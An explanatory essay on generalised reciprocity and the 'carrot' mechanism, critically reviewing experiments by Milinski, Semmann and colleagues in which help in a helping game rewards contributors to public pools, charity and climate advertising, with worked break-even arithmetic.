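# Generalised reciprocity and the carrot mechanism: how rewarding cooperation in a separate game sustains cooperation

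## Repayment by third parties and the two games used to study it

Generalised reciprocity is the repayment of help by someone other than the person who received it. It can help sustain common goods such as a fish stock, a clean stairwell or a stable climate, which anyone can enjoy without contributing. People who know that someone contributed to such a good may later help that person in an unrelated matter, and refuse the same help to those who gave nothing. Biologists and economists have studied this since the early 2000s, mostly with mathematical models and simple games that students play for money.

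Suppose the households on a private road clear the snow together every winter, but one man stays indoors and still drives on the cleared road. Later his car breaks down, and he asks a neighbour for a lift to the station. He has harmed her no more than anyone else on the road, but she remembers that he didn't shovel and tells him she has no time. She would probably have driven him if he had shovelled. She doesn't fine or scold him, and refusing saves her a trip.

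### Three kinds of reciprocity and their names

Suppose Anna helps Ben. If Ben later helps Anna, that is direct reciprocity. If Clara, a third person, hears about Anna's help and later helps Anna, that is indirect reciprocity. If Ben then helps Clara because he received help himself, regardless of what Clara has done in the past, that is upstream reciprocity.

Indirect and upstream reciprocity can look the same, since in both a person gives to one partner and receives from another. *The Social Contagion of Generosity* (2014) distinguishes them by which comes first. Under upstream reciprocity, a person receives first and then gives, probably out of gratitude or a sense of obligation. Under indirect reciprocity, she gives first, and researchers generally assume that she does so to earn a reputation that will bring her help. The difference matters a good deal for common goods, because a selfish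 person has a reason to shovel if help goes to people known to shovel, but little or none if it goes to whoever comes along next.

The two also require different information. A donor who practises indirect reciprocity has to know the recipient's record, whereas for upstream reciprocity she need only remember how others have treated her. *Reciprocity on the Hardwood* (2012), a study of passing among professional basketball players, tested for indirect reciprocity by counting the assists the receiving player had given to others, and for upstream reciprocity by counting the assists the passing player had received from others.

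The mathematician Karl Sigmund, in *Punish or perish?* (2007), calls the two kinds of repayment vicarious and misdirected reciprocity. In vicarious reciprocity, a bystander helps Joe on Bill's behalf because he saw Joe help Bill. In misdirected reciprocity, someone whom Ted has helped is grateful and helps Bob, a passer-by. People can repay harm in both ways too. The bystander may hurt Joe for hurting Bill, and a man whom Ted has angered may vent his anger on Bob.

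Other labels are used less consistently. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, call the misdirected kind "upstream" and the vicarious kind "downstream", but Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, reverses these labels. The meaning of "generalised reciprocity" varies even more. Biologists mostly use it for the misdirected kind. Rutte and Taborsky (2007), in *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, applied the term to rats that pulled food towards an unknown partner more often after they had received help themselves. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, treats "generalized" and "upstream" as synonyms and sets the subject aside because upstream reciprocity needs no reputation. Social scientists often use the term more loosely. *Paying It Forward* (2026), on public opinion about foreign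 aid, treats "indirect" and "generalized" reciprocity as one idea, and Sigmund's 2012 paper extends the term to include rewards and punishments.

From here on, "generalised reciprocity" means any repayment through third parties, and "upstream reciprocity" means the narrower kind that biologists call generalised reciprocity. The snowy road example is a case of indirect reciprocity.

### The public goods game

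The public goods game models the snow-clearing problem with money. Each player decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to pay into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they paid. Players who pay in are called contributors, and those who don't are called free riders.

In a common version, four players each choose whether to pay €1 into a pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and splits it equally among all four, so each euro paid in returns 50 cents to the payer and gives the other three €1.50 between them. Paying in therefore makes the group €1 richer and the payer 50 cents poorer, whatever the other players do.

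| Contributors among the four | Net gain of each contributor | Net gain of each free rider | Net gain of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | €1.00 | – | €4.00 |
| 3 | €0.50 | €1.50 | €3.00 |
| 2 | €0.00 | €1.00 | €2.00 |
| 1 | –€0.50 | €0.50 | €1.00 |
| 0 | – | €0.00 | €0.00 |

If the other three players contribute, a player gets €1 by contributing and €1.50 by free riding, a gain of 50 cents. Free riding gains her the same amount if nobody else contributes. Within any row, a free rider is €1 ahead of a contributor, but a player gains less than that by free riding because her own choice changes which row the group ends up in.

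In general, with *N* players and a multiplier *r*, each unit paid in returns *r*/*N* units to the payer. The game is a dilemma when *r* is greater than 1, so that the group gains, but smaller than *N*, so that the payer loses. Experimenters vary both numbers. Sigmund's textbook example has six players and a tripled pool, which again returns half of each payment. In an example from the biologist Dirk Semmann's *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003), six players share a pool multiplied by 3.6, and each euro returns 60 cents. If only three people take part and the multiplier stays the same, each euro returns €1.20, so the payer profits from contributing and there is no longer a dilemma.

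Where the dilemma does hold, a player who cares only about her own income should contribute nothing in any round. Real players contribute more, at least at first. In experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, which Sigmund reviews, players who could not punish one another contributed slightly more than half of their money on average, and contributions fell over the rounds.

Contributions usually start fairly high and then decline, but how far they fall is less settled. Semmann describes a decline towards zero, and Nowak and Sigmund write that the initial willingness to contribute often vanishes within a few rounds. But *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (2025) summarises the experiments on anonymous games as showing that cooperation levels off at a lower rate and persists. Some players may keep contributing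 because they care about the others, and some because they have misunderstood the rules.

Reciprocity among the players themselves does surprisingly little to stop the decline. It works well between two people, since each can answer the other's refusal with a refusal. In a larger group, it is unclear what reciprocating would even mean. Sigmund asks whom a player should reciprocate with if one partner contributes and another free-rides. A player in the public goods game can't direct her response at one person. She can only stop contributing, which, as *When Punishment Pays* (2013) points out, punishes every member of the group, contributors included. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2016), in *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem*, add a coordination problem. Players who would like to act against a free rider can't easily act together, so some end up worse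 off than others, and this inequality discourages them from contributing in later rounds.

### The helping game

In the helping game, players meet in pairs, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can pay a cost *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*, or she can keep her money. Everyone plays both roles over many rounds, but the players know that the experimenter rules out direct reciprocity by arranging the pairs so that no recipient can repay the same donor.

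Theorists often call this game the donation game, as in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023), while Milinski calls it the indirect reciprocity game. The stakes also vary. In one of Sigmund's examples, the donor pays $1 to give the recipient $3. In Semmann's experiments, the donor paid 2.50 German marks to give the recipient 4.

If every player gives once and receives once, each gains *b* – *c*, which is 1.50 marks with Semmann's stakes. But any single donor does even better by refusing, because she keeps her 2.50 marks and the recipient can do nothing about it. If she has a selfish reason to give, it must be how other people will act when they learn of her decision.

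Experimenters therefore give donors some information about the recipient's past decisions and try to keep anything else from influencing them. Players usually do not interact face to face, and in the usual set-up even the experimenters can't tell who made which decision. In Milinski's experiments each player has a pseudonym, so other players can recognise her record throughout the session without learning who she is.

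Claus Wedekind and Milinski ran an early test of this kind, which Milinski describes in his review. Eighty Swiss students played in eight groups of ten. In each of six rounds, every student was a donor once and a recipient once. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and was worth 4 to the recipient. Before deciding, the donor saw every "yes" and "no" the recipient had given as a donor. In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had on average a more generous record than those who got none. Donors therefore seem to consider the record, at least when it is shown to them. In this experiment, though, the record included only decisions from the helping game itself.

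### Linking the two games

Most models of indirect reciprocity are limited because, as *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* (2022) notes, players build their reputation in the same game in which they use it. Linked games are two games whose players can see, in one, what each person did in the other. In the pairing relevant here, the players first decide whether to pay into the public pool. They then play the helping game, where each donor can see whether her recipient paid.

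Only information links the two games. No money moves between them, and the rules of both stay the same. In the laboratory, players need only keep the same pseudonym throughout while the experimenter shows their past decisions. On the snowy road, the neighbours remember how each person behaved.

The carrot is the help that donors in the helping game give to contributors and withhold from free riders. The stick is the fine, a loss that one player imposes on another at a cost to herself. Milinski and the economist Bettina Rockenbach used both terms in the title of a 2012 paper, *On the interaction of the stick and the carrot in social dilemmas*.

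A little arithmetic shows how large the carrot has to be. In the four-player game with a doubled pool, contributing €1 costs a player 50 cents on balance. Suppose that one round of the helping game follows, in which she may receive help worth €2. Contributing then pays if it raises her chance of getting that help by more than 25 percentage points, since a quarter of €2 is 50 cents. In symbols, if donors help contributors with probability *p* and free riders with probability *q*, a contribution of size *C* pays when

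(*p* – *q*) × *b* > *C* × (1 – *r*/*N*).

The left side is what a good record earns in the helping game, and the right side is what the player gives up in the public goods game. If donors help everybody, *p* and *q* are equal and there is no incentive to contribute. The incentive depends on donors being selective, which the formula assumes and only experiments can establish. Milinski, Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck found this selectivity in 2002 when they alternated the two games, and contributions stayed high.

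Fining a free rider costs the punisher money, whereas withholding help saves the donor money. In a typical design that Milinski describes, a player pays €1 to make another lose €3. The money goes to the experimenter, so the group is €4 poorer, and contributors are tempted to leave the expense of punishing to others. With Semmann's stakes, a donor who refuses to help a free rider denies him 4 marks and keeps the 2.50 marks that helping would have cost her, so the group loses 1.50 marks. Panchanathan and Boyd's *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004) makes the same point, that withholding aid benefits the individual at the group's expense. But if onlookers think badly of the donor for refusing, she may later lose more help than she saved.

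Semmann also argues that refusing to help a free rider, unlike fining one, requires no special rule or urge to punish, because donors in the helping game already refuse to help people with a poor record.

Whether to call this rewarding or punishing depends partly on what people expect. Nowak and Sigmund do both, describing donations to contributors as rewards and the refusal to help free riders as a form of costless punishment. Where everyone expects help, a refusal surely feels like a penalty. But "carrot" is the better word in the sense that a refusal takes nothing from the free rider that he already had. Unlike refusing, helping a contributor has a cost *c*, which the donor bears in full and never gets back from that person, so she needs a reason of her own to go on helping.

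## The experiment that alternated the two games

In 2002 Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck published an experiment in *Nature* that tested whether people keep paying into a public pool when they also depend on one another's help in a second game. Researchers already knew that contributions hold up when players can fine free riders, but according to *Reputation both pays off and solves social dilemmas* (Milinski, 2003), nobody had found another remedy.

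### The set-up

The players were 114 first-year students in Hamburg, divided into 19 groups of six. Milinski's team likes to recruit first-years because they are short of money and don't yet know the research, according to MaxPlanckResearch's *Egoism May Facilitate Cooperation* (2008).

Each student began with 20 marks, then worth about £10, and sat between opaque partitions with a silent yes-or-no switch. According to Semmann's description of the general procedure, each student connected her switch with a cable she picked from a tangle on the floor, so that not even the experimenters could learn who had which pseudonym. At the end she went alone into a booth and emptied the envelope that bore her pseudonym. The experimenters told everyone to try to earn as much as possible, which makes it less likely that students contributed merely to please them.

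In a public goods round, all six players decided at the same time whether to pay 2.50 marks into the pool. The computer then doubled the money and divided it equally among the six. If five of them paid, everyone received 4.17 marks, so each contributor gained 1.67 marks and the free rider gained 4.17. A screen showed for 20 seconds who had paid and what each player had gained.

In each helping round, every player was a donor once and a recipient once. A donor could give up 2.50 marks so that the recipient received 4. Before deciding, the donor saw on screen what the recipient had done so far in both games.

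Ten groups alternated the games for 16 rounds, starting with a helping round. The other nine played eight public goods rounds in a row and then eight helping rounds. Every group finished with four more public goods rounds. In round 17, the first of these, the experimenters told about half the groups that all the remaining rounds would be public goods rounds. The other groups weren't told this, so as far as they knew, another helping round could come at any time.

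### What the players did

Milinski and his colleagues counted each group as a single observation, because players who watch one another don't decide independently. In the table, *P* is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they found.

| Comparison | Number of groups | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions in the first and eighth public goods rounds, games in blocks | 9 | Lower in the eighth | *t* = 6.96, *P* < 0.0001 |
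| Contributions in the first and eighth public goods rounds, games alternating | 10 | No significant difference | *t* = 0.90, *P* = 0.40 |
| Average contributions over those eight rounds, alternating against blocks | 10 and 9 | Higher with alternation | *t* = 4.83, *P* < 0.0002 |
| Refusals of help to players who had just free-ridden or just contributed, games alternating | 10 | More for free riders | *t* = 3.7, *P* = 0.005 |
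| Contributions in rounds 17–20 with and without the announcement, after alternation | 5 and 5 | Lower with the announcement | *t* = 4.46, *P* = 0.002 |
| Contributions in rounds 17–20 with and without the announcement, after blocks | 5 and 4 | Lower with the announcement | *t* = 6.63, *P* = 0.0003 |

In the groups that played the games in blocks, contributions fell over the first eight rounds, as they usually do in this game. In the alternating groups they didn't fall significantly, though with only ten groups a slight decline could have gone undetected. The block groups became cooperative again as soon as the helping game began (*t* = 2.9, *P* < 0.02), but that test compares two rather different decisions, contributing to a pool and giving to a single person.

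The paper's abstract exaggerates the fall when it states that contributions "drop quickly to zero" if players expect no more helping rounds. Milinski wrote in his later review that they "collapsed". But the vertical axis of the paper's graph runs from 35% to 95%, so even players who had nothing more to gain from a good record still contributed in at least a third of their decisions on average.

The abstract also reports higher profits for all players under alternation. The researchers tested the amount each group earned in its first eight public goods rounds, which restates the contributions result. Each contribution of 2.50 marks becomes 5 marks in the players' accounts, so a group's profit is 2.50 marks times its number of contributions, up to a maximum of 120 marks. The test of earnings therefore gives the same *t* of 4.83 as the test of contributions. The graph of earnings starts at 50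 marks, which corresponds to 20 of 48 possible contributions, so the block groups must also have contributed more than 40% of the time on average.

Donors in the alternating groups refused help more often to players who had free-ridden in the previous round than to players who had contributed. But they may have been responding to how those players behaved in the helping game rather than to their contributions to the pool. A player who withholds money from the pool may well be stingy in the helping game too, and donors saw both records together. The paper reports no test that separates the two explanations.

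The block groups provide cleaner evidence. In their first helping round, players had no record of helping except for decisions made earlier in that round, so donors had to judge them mainly by the eight public goods rounds. Players who had refused to contribute most often in those rounds tended to be refused help most often (an average correlation of 0.49, *P* < 0.04). Donors therefore seem to take free riding in the public goods game into account when deciding whom to help.

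The best evidence that players contributed for the sake of their reputation comes from the last four rounds. All the groups were then playing the same game, and groups on the same schedule differed only in what they had been told about later rounds. Contributions fell in the groups that knew no helping round would follow, but held up in the others, although no helping round came for them either. There were very few groups, but the gap was large compared with the variation among them, and it appeared after both schedules.

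### When a contribution pays for itself

Selective donors give players some incentive to contribute, but the incentive may still be too small to cover the cost. A contributor pays 2.50 marks and gets back a sixth of the resulting 5 marks, so her net cost is

2.50 – 5.00/6 = 1.67 marks.

Help is worth 4 marks to her. If her contribution affects only the next helping round, she gains from contributing when it raises her chance of getting help by more than 1.67/4, or about 42 percentage points, which is a large increase. If donors helped free riders 40% of the time, they would have to help contributors more than 82% of the time.

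It isn't clear that the donors were that selective. The paper shows how often they refused each kind of player as two bars on a scale from 0 to 0.9, and its text gives only the result of the test. The test shows that the gap was greater than zero, but a gap much smaller than 42 points could have been just as statistically significant.

But a contribution probably counted for longer than one round, because the screen showed a player's whole history. If it helped her equally in two later rounds, a gap of 21 points in each would be enough. A contribution in round 2 of the alternating schedule stayed visible for seven more helping rounds, and if it helped equally in all of them, the gap need only be 6 points. That is surely too low, since one decision matters less as others accumulate. The gap at which contributing early in the session became worthwhile was therefore somewhere between 6 and 42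 points, and players could only guess where, because they didn't know how many rounds there would be.

The same arithmetic makes the decline in the block groups harder to explain. Donors would see their contributions in all eight helping rounds that followed, so they had at least as much to gain from a good record as the alternating groups did. The experimenters had told them at the start that they would play both games, yet they contributed less and less. Perhaps they didn't foresee how donors would use the record, or perhaps a reward several rounds away was too distant to motivate them. Once they had played the helping game, they kept contributing in rounds 17 to 20 unless they knew that no more helping rounds would follow. Both schedules put reputations at stake, so the difference between them probably has more to do with how soon, and how visibly, the consequences arrive.

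In the alternating groups, players said yes more often in the public goods game than in the helping game (*t* = 3.99, *P* < 0.004). Helping costs a donor the full 2.50 marks, whereas contributing costs a player 1.67 after her share of the pool comes back. Semmann and his co-authors think that a refusal damaged a player's reputation about equally in either game. If so, contributing to the pool was a third cheaper way to protect a reputation, which may help explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that players turned down free riders in the helping game, so even cooperative people had reason to say no there.

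These results do not explain why donors kept paying 2.50 marks to reward contributors. Panchanathan and Boyd addressed that question two years later with a model of when the arrangement is stable.

### Other explanations for the result

Semmann himself raises the possibility that the players were confused. Switching between two games might overload people with information and make them fall back on cooperating. Once the switching stopped, they would have enough attention to work out that free riding pays. The last four rounds count against this, because the groups that heard no announcement also stopped switching but went on contributing. Confusion could explain their behaviour only if merely expecting another switch was enough to overload them. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004), in *Strategic investment in reputation*, later kept the mixture of games and varied only whether donors could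 see a player's contribution. Players contributed more when donors could see it.

A more serious alternative is that donors who helped contributors may have been returning a favour. The same six people played both games, and every contribution put 83 pfennigs into the account of each of the other five. The experimenters paired players in a way that prevented repayment within the helping game, but donors could still repay contributions to the pool. Milinski concedes that this direct reciprocity could have been the incentive to contribute. To address the objection, Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2005), in *Reputation is valuable within and outside one's own social group*, had some donors judge people who had contributed to a different pool, and these donors were just as selective.

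The announcement in round 17 that there would be no more helping rounds "until the end of the game" also reminded players that the session was nearing its end. This is a weakness, because some may have stopped contributing for that reason, whatever they thought about their reputations.

### Later experiments with linked games

The 2005 experiment also comes closest to repeating the alternating design, although it came from the same laboratory. Semmann reports that 228 students alternated the games for 12 rounds with stakes of €1.25 and €2.00, which give the same break-even point of 42 percentage points. Cooperation was 79% in the first round and 70% in the third, then stayed fairly steady up to the eleventh. After round 12, the experimenters announced that only public goods rounds would follow, and contributions dropped significantly over the next four rounds (*P* = 0.001). The pattern is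 the same as in 2002, but the evidence is weaker because no groups played without alternation to provide a comparison for the steady level. Also, the two rounds that Semmann compared to test for steadiness, the third and the eleventh, were both helping rounds.

In *Think global, act local* (2016), Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues tried a similar design on a much larger scale. They put 646 people into groups averaging 39 members. In each of 20 rounds, a player first decided how much of 20 units to pay into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and shared out. She then played a two-way version of the helping game with each of two neighbours, in which either player could pay 6 units to give the other 18. Players could see what their neighbours had paid into the pool in some groups but not in others.

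In groups where neighbours could see contributions, players contributed about 5.7 units more on average, and contributions didn't decline significantly. In the other groups, contributions fell by about a third of a unit per round. Both sets of groups switched between games every round, so switching alone evidently doesn't keep contributions up. This is better evidence against the confusion explanation than anything in the 2002 experiment.

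The players in this experiment kept the same neighbours throughout and could repay them, so it isn't a pure case of indirect reciprocity. A second experiment by Hauser and colleagues does weaken the idea that donors were only returning a favour from the pool. It used a public goods game for 1,000 people, each of whom had a single partner in the other game. A unit contributed by one partner was worth only two thousandths of a unit to the other, so there was almost no favour to repay. Contributions still held steady over ten rounds when partners could see each other's, and declined when they saw a stranger's instead.

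The experiment with smaller groups also gives a rough idea of the size of the incentive. Players who knew their neighbours' contributions were about 20 percentage points less likely than players who didn't to help a neighbour who had paid in less than they had, and only slightly more likely to help one who had paid in as much or more. The gap in help between low and high contributors was therefore around 24 points. Since two neighbours could together give a player 36 units, matching their contributions was worth somewhat under 9 units a round. Each unit contributed had a net cost of about 0.95 units, so a player who caught up with the neighbours recovered the cost within the round only if it took no more than about 9 extra units out of 20. Low contributors paid in about 2 units more in the next round if both neighbours refused to help, but a single refusal made no difference.

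A contributor can also profit when people choose whom they play with. Sylwester and Roberts had people play a public goods game and then pick a partner for a second cooperative game. Players wanted larger contributors as partners more often, and these contributors received more in the second game. The benefit of being chosen by a more cooperative partner exceeded the cost of contributing. The break-even condition clearly held here because of partner choice, whereas in Milinski's experiment the computer assigned recipients to donors. Sylwester and Roberts call their mechanism competitive altruism and regard it as an alternative to indirect reciprocity.

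Selective help doesn't always raise contributions. In *Indirect Reciprocity, Resource Sharing, and Environmental Risk*, Howe, Murphy and colleagues (2016) report an experiment with 136 people in three villages on the Kamchatka Peninsula in Siberia, where many live by fishing, herding and gathering. In each round, every player divided 50 hours between working alone and working with a group of usually five. An hour alone earned the player 10 rubles, while an hour with the group earned 20 rubles split equally among its members, or 4 each in a group of five. Afterwards, players could give one another money. In most versions of the game, one member of each group lost all her earnings from that round before the giving began, as might happen to someone who falls ill or whose food spoils.

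The villagers gave mostly to the person who had suffered the loss. In the version where players could follow one another's records from round to round, that person received 5.66 rubles more for each hour she had worked with the group. But people did not work with the group more in this version than in one where nobody could see anyone's hours before deciding whom to help.

The arithmetic explains why. A player had a one-in-five chance of the loss, so an hour with the group could be expected to bring her

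0.2 × 5.66 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.3 rubles.

An hour alone brought her 0.8 × 10 = 8 rubles. To make up the loss, the others would have had to give a player 24 rubles for each hour, more than four times what they gave. Contributions didn't rise, but this isn't really a failure to replicate the 2002 result, because donors were selective, as in Hamburg, and the reward was too small to make contributing worthwhile.

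Howe and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments succeeded partly because they made rewards and punishments unusually powerful. In some of them, one unit spent on a reward or a fine changes the other player's income by three. When Milinski's donors gave 2.50 marks, the recipient got 4, whereas in Kamchatka each ruble given was worth only one ruble to the recipient. Howe and colleagues point out that it is much less clear how often people outside the laboratory can help one another on such favourable terms.

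## How far a reputation carries from one setting to another

The donors who rewarded contributors in Hamburg had shared a pool with them and seen them contribute. Outside the laboratory, the person who could reward a good deed often has less connection to it. A man who shovels snow on his own road may one day need a lift from someone who lives two streets away and never uses that road. Milinski argues that this hardly matters, because reputation works like money. People earn it through any sacrifice that benefits others, and they can spend it wherever they need help. He and his colleagues tested the idea by moving the good deed further and further from the people who might reward it.

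### One player with two names

If players contribute for the sake of their reputation, they should contribute less when donors in the helping game can't see what they contributed. Semmann and colleagues tested this in 2004 by giving each player two pseudonyms. Each player used one, her reputation name, in every helping round. In the public goods game she sometimes played under that name, so later donors would see what she had done, and sometimes under her second name, which never appeared in the helping game. She always knew which name she was using.

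The players were 120 students in Bonn, Hamburg and Kiel, in 20 groups of six. After ten introductory rounds, which mixed the two games, they played 15 public goods rounds in a row. Half the groups used their reputation names for the first ten of these and their second names for the last five. The other half used the names in the reverse order.

| Order of names | Contributions in rounds 11–20 | Contributions in rounds 21–25 | Test |
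|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation name, then second name | 63.0% | 43.7% | *P* = 0.047 |
| Second name, then reputation name | 48.2% | 66.0% | *P* = 0.009 |

Contributions usually fall over time, so the drop from 63.0% to 43.7% could partly reflect that ordinary decline. But the decline cannot explain the rise from 48.2% to 66.0% when the order was reversed.

Contributions made under a reputation name were never rewarded, because no helping round followed in which a donor could have seen them. Contributing €1.25 cost a player 83 cents after her share of the pool, so someone who contributed under her reputation name in all ten rounds gave up €8.33 of the €10 she had started with. The students couldn't have known that no reward would come, because the experimenters didn't tell them how many rounds there would be or in what order. The prospect of a reward was evidently enough to make them contribute.

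Semmann's payout figures don't quite agree with his contribution rates. Since the pool doubles, the average payout per player is €2.50 times the share of players who contribute. In the groups that used their reputation names last, the payouts of €1.65 and €1.20 match the contribution rates. In the other groups he gives €1.74 and €1.06, which would require contribution rates of about 70% and 42%. Either the rates or the payouts for these groups must contain an error, but the gap in contributions is at least 19 percentage points either way.

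Even under their reputation names, players withheld about a third of the possible contributions, so Semmann overstates the result in concluding that being recognised can remove the dilemma and that players "almost maximized" the public resource. Players also contributed 44% to 48% of the time when donors would never find out. By this measure, the link to the helping game added 18 or 19 percentage points, less than a third of what they contributed under their reputation names.

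Semmann suspects that playing the two games together raises cooperation somewhat by itself, which could explain some of the other contributions. Players also still saw what everyone had contributed after each round, under whichever name, so a player might contribute in the hope that the others would keep doing so. Kindness and confusion probably played a part too, as in any public goods game. Separating these explanations would require groups that never played the helping game, and the experiment had none. But the level of contributions isn't unusual, since the groups that played the two games in blocks in 2002 also contributed more than 40% of the time on average.

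The design may even exaggerate the effect of reputation. Every player had both names, so each switch between them drew her attention to whether free riding was now safe. People rarely get such a clear signal outside the laboratory. The closest everyday example Semmann gives is a visit to another village, where free riding does not damage a visitor's reputation at home unless gossip reaches people there.

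### Contributors to someone else's pool

To test whether donors were only repaying money from the pool, Semmann and colleagues in 2005 also had them decide whether to help people who had never contributed to their pool. Twelve students at a time sat in one room and formed two public goods groups of six, each with its own pool. For the helping rounds, three players from each group swapped groups, so each player met two people who had shared her pool and three who had not. All twelve could watch every decision in both groups on the screen.

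Donors refused free riders more often than they refused contributors, whether the recipient belonged to their own pool (*P* = 0.002) or to the other (*P* = 0.01). Semmann found no detectable difference between recipients from the donor's own pool and those from the other, either in two group-level tests (*P* = 0.74 and *P* = 0.54) or across all 1,140 individual decisions that followed a public goods round (*P* = 0.82).

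This null result is evidence about repayment only if donors knew who had shared their pool, and many didn't. In a questionnaire after the game, 103 of the 228 students said they had not been aware of who had shared it. Milinski later wrote in a review that players treated the two groups alike "even though they recognized them", but this can be true of at most 125 students. Of those, 3 said they had always used the information, 35 often, 58 seldom and 18 never, while 11 didn't specify.

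Semmann therefore repeated the analysis with 170 decisions by the 38 students who had always or often used the information. These donors still helped contributors more than free riders (*P* = 0.017) and still showed no preference for their own pool (*P* = 0.91). This is better evidence than the whole-sample result, because these students were the most likely to repay a favour. But with only 170 decisions, the analysis could easily have missed a modest preference.

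The test could also miss donors who repay what others have done to them. Compared with how she treats people in other pools, such a donor should be more likely to help contributors in her own pool and less likely to help free riders in it. As Semmann describes it, the analysis of individual decisions tests whether sharing a pool changed the overall chance of help, so these two effects could cancel out.

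The evidence from the 103 unaware donors is also inconclusive. They couldn't have singled out the people who had paid them, but some may have thought of all twelve players as one group and of every contributor as a benefactor.

The more robust finding is that donors gave any reward to people who contributed to the other pool. Those contributions gave the donor nothing, so unless she confused the groups, she had no favour to return. Hauser and colleagues' 1,000-person game, in which each contribution gave the donor almost nothing, suggests the same. Direct repayment probably plays some part in the original design, but the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on it.

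The "other group" was much like the first, since its members were fellow students who sat in the same room and played by the same rules. Semmann expects reputations to transfer less well between cultures, where conduct that is polite in one may be rude in the other.

A recent theoretical dispute concerns who meets whom in the second game. Schnell and Muthukrishna modelled people who can cooperate with nobody, only with their own group, or with other groups as well. Each person then meets a partner who may help, depending on that person's reputation. They concluded that indirect reciprocity alone is not enough to stabilise large-scale cooperation. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024) reply in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation* that the model makes the important assumption that the partner always comes from the person's own group. Semmann's players, by contrast, did meet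 people from the other pool. Where such meetings are rare, a person who gives to outsiders has to rely on her own group for any reward.

### Donations to charity

Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck had tested that case in an experiment published in 2002, in which students could donate to UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund. Neither UNICEF nor the people it helps could give anything back.

The experiment had 12 groups, each with six ordinary players and a seventh whom the experimenters had secretly instructed. In each of 16 rounds, every player decided whether to help another player, at the usual stakes, and then whether to give 2.50 marks to UNICEF, which would receive 4. Players deciding whether to help could see the recipient's earlier decisions of both kinds. Semmann notes that the team chose UNICEF because nobody doubted its trustworthiness, and that gifts to a less trusted organisation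 might have earned less.

Ordinary players who gave more to UNICEF received more help than their generosity in the helping game would predict (*P* < 0.01). How much players gave to UNICEF was almost unrelated to how much they gave to other players, so the extra help wasn't simply a reward for being generous to everyone. The 2002 experiment with the public pool did not rule out that explanation.

The instructed players allow an even cleaner comparison, because all of them alternated between yes and no when asked to help another player. Six always gave to UNICEF, and the other six never did. Donors refused to help the givers 30% of the time and the non-givers 52% of the time. Semmann reports *P* = 0.033, from a test that gives extra weight to the expected direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.05, so the result is borderline, and it rests on only six players of each kind.

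The givers received 12.80 marks more than the non-givers over the whole game, but they had paid UNICEF 40 marks, 2.50 in each of 16 rounds. Each mark they donated therefore brought back only about a third of a mark, 0.33 by Semmann's calculation. The extra help averaged 0.80 marks per round, so giving left a player 1.70 marks poorer each round on average.

The break-even condition explains why the return was so poor. Unlike a contributor to the public pool, a donor to UNICEF gets no part of her money back and bears the full 2.50 marks. With help worth 4 marks, giving in every round pays only if it raises her chance of receiving help by

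2.50/4 = 62.5 percentage points.

The actual difference was a little over 20 points. This comparison, between a player who always gave and one who never did, already includes the lasting effect of a good record within the game, so it is hard to object that a good reputation would have paid off over a longer period. A player who gave only occasionally may have earned more per mark if a few donations are enough to make a good impression, but the experiment doesn't show whether they are.

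The carrot was therefore much too small to make giving to charity profitable for a player who cares only about her own income. It cut the cost of giving by about a third, which might persuade someone who already wanted to give. The same 20 points would not have covered the 42-point cost of contributing to a public pool either. Donors may reward contributors to their own pool more generously than they reward people who give to charity, but the UNICEF result shows that donors can be clearly selective and still leave the good deed unprofitable.

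Milinski adds in his review that students gave "dramatically less" to UNICEF in control groups where nobody else learned of their donations. Many of the public donors must therefore have wanted something from being seen to give. They may have overestimated how much help they would get in return, or valued the others' good opinion for its own sake.

After the last round, the experimenters unexpectedly asked each student to vote by secret ballot for one member of the group as a possible delegate to the students' council. Players who had given more to UNICEF received more votes, even after Semmann allowed for what they had given to other players (*P* = 0.01). The equivalent test for gifts to other players was not significant (*P* = 0.12). Semmann infers that charity has the stronger influence on political reputation, but the difference between the two results could be due to chance, and he reports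 no test of it.

He also points out that the six instructed givers received 8 votes and the six non-givers 3. With so few votes, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a fifth of the time. The election is interesting mainly because voting is free, whereas giving help in the game costs 2.50 marks. People may reward a good reputation more readily when it costs them nothing.

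### Contributions to protecting the climate

In *Stabilizing the Earth's climate is not a losing game* (2006), the same team, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, tested a benefit even more remote from the players. Students paid into a pool, but instead of sharing out the money, the experimenters doubled it and spent it on an advertisement in a widely read daily newspaper, with information about the climate and simple rules for emitting less carbon dioxide. Any benefit would be spread over the whole world, so each player's own share was practically zero.

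The climate game had 156 players in groups of six. According to the Max Planck Society's *People want to be seen helping the climate*, they contributed anonymously in every second round and publicly in the others. Between these rounds they played a helping game, in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave. Donors could see what the recipient had given in the public climate rounds and in earlier helping rounds, but not in the anonymous rounds. Half the groups also read a summary of climate research by experts from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology.

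Students gave something even when nobody would know. They gave more if they had read the experts' summary, and substantially more when they gave publicly. In the helping game, players rewarded those who had paid for the advertisement. As in the experiment with two names, the same people gave under both conditions, so the difference can't be due to some groups having more generous members.

The public contributors did not necessarily come out ahead. Milinski and colleagues write only that altruism "may" turn into a net personal benefit if the gain in reputation is large enough. None of the money came back from the pool, so contributors, like donors to UNICEF, could recover it only through help from other players. If a gift in the helping game was the same size as a contribution to the pool, steady contributing would have had to raise a player's chance of receiving help by 50 percentage points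 to pay for itself, which is more than twice the difference that donors to UNICEF achieved.

The researchers describe the reward as going to people who sustain the climate, which slightly overstates the result. The students saw somebody pay for an advertisement that asked other people to use less fuel. A player who gave up her own flight or car journey would be making a different kind of sacrifice, which onlookers would find much harder to verify.

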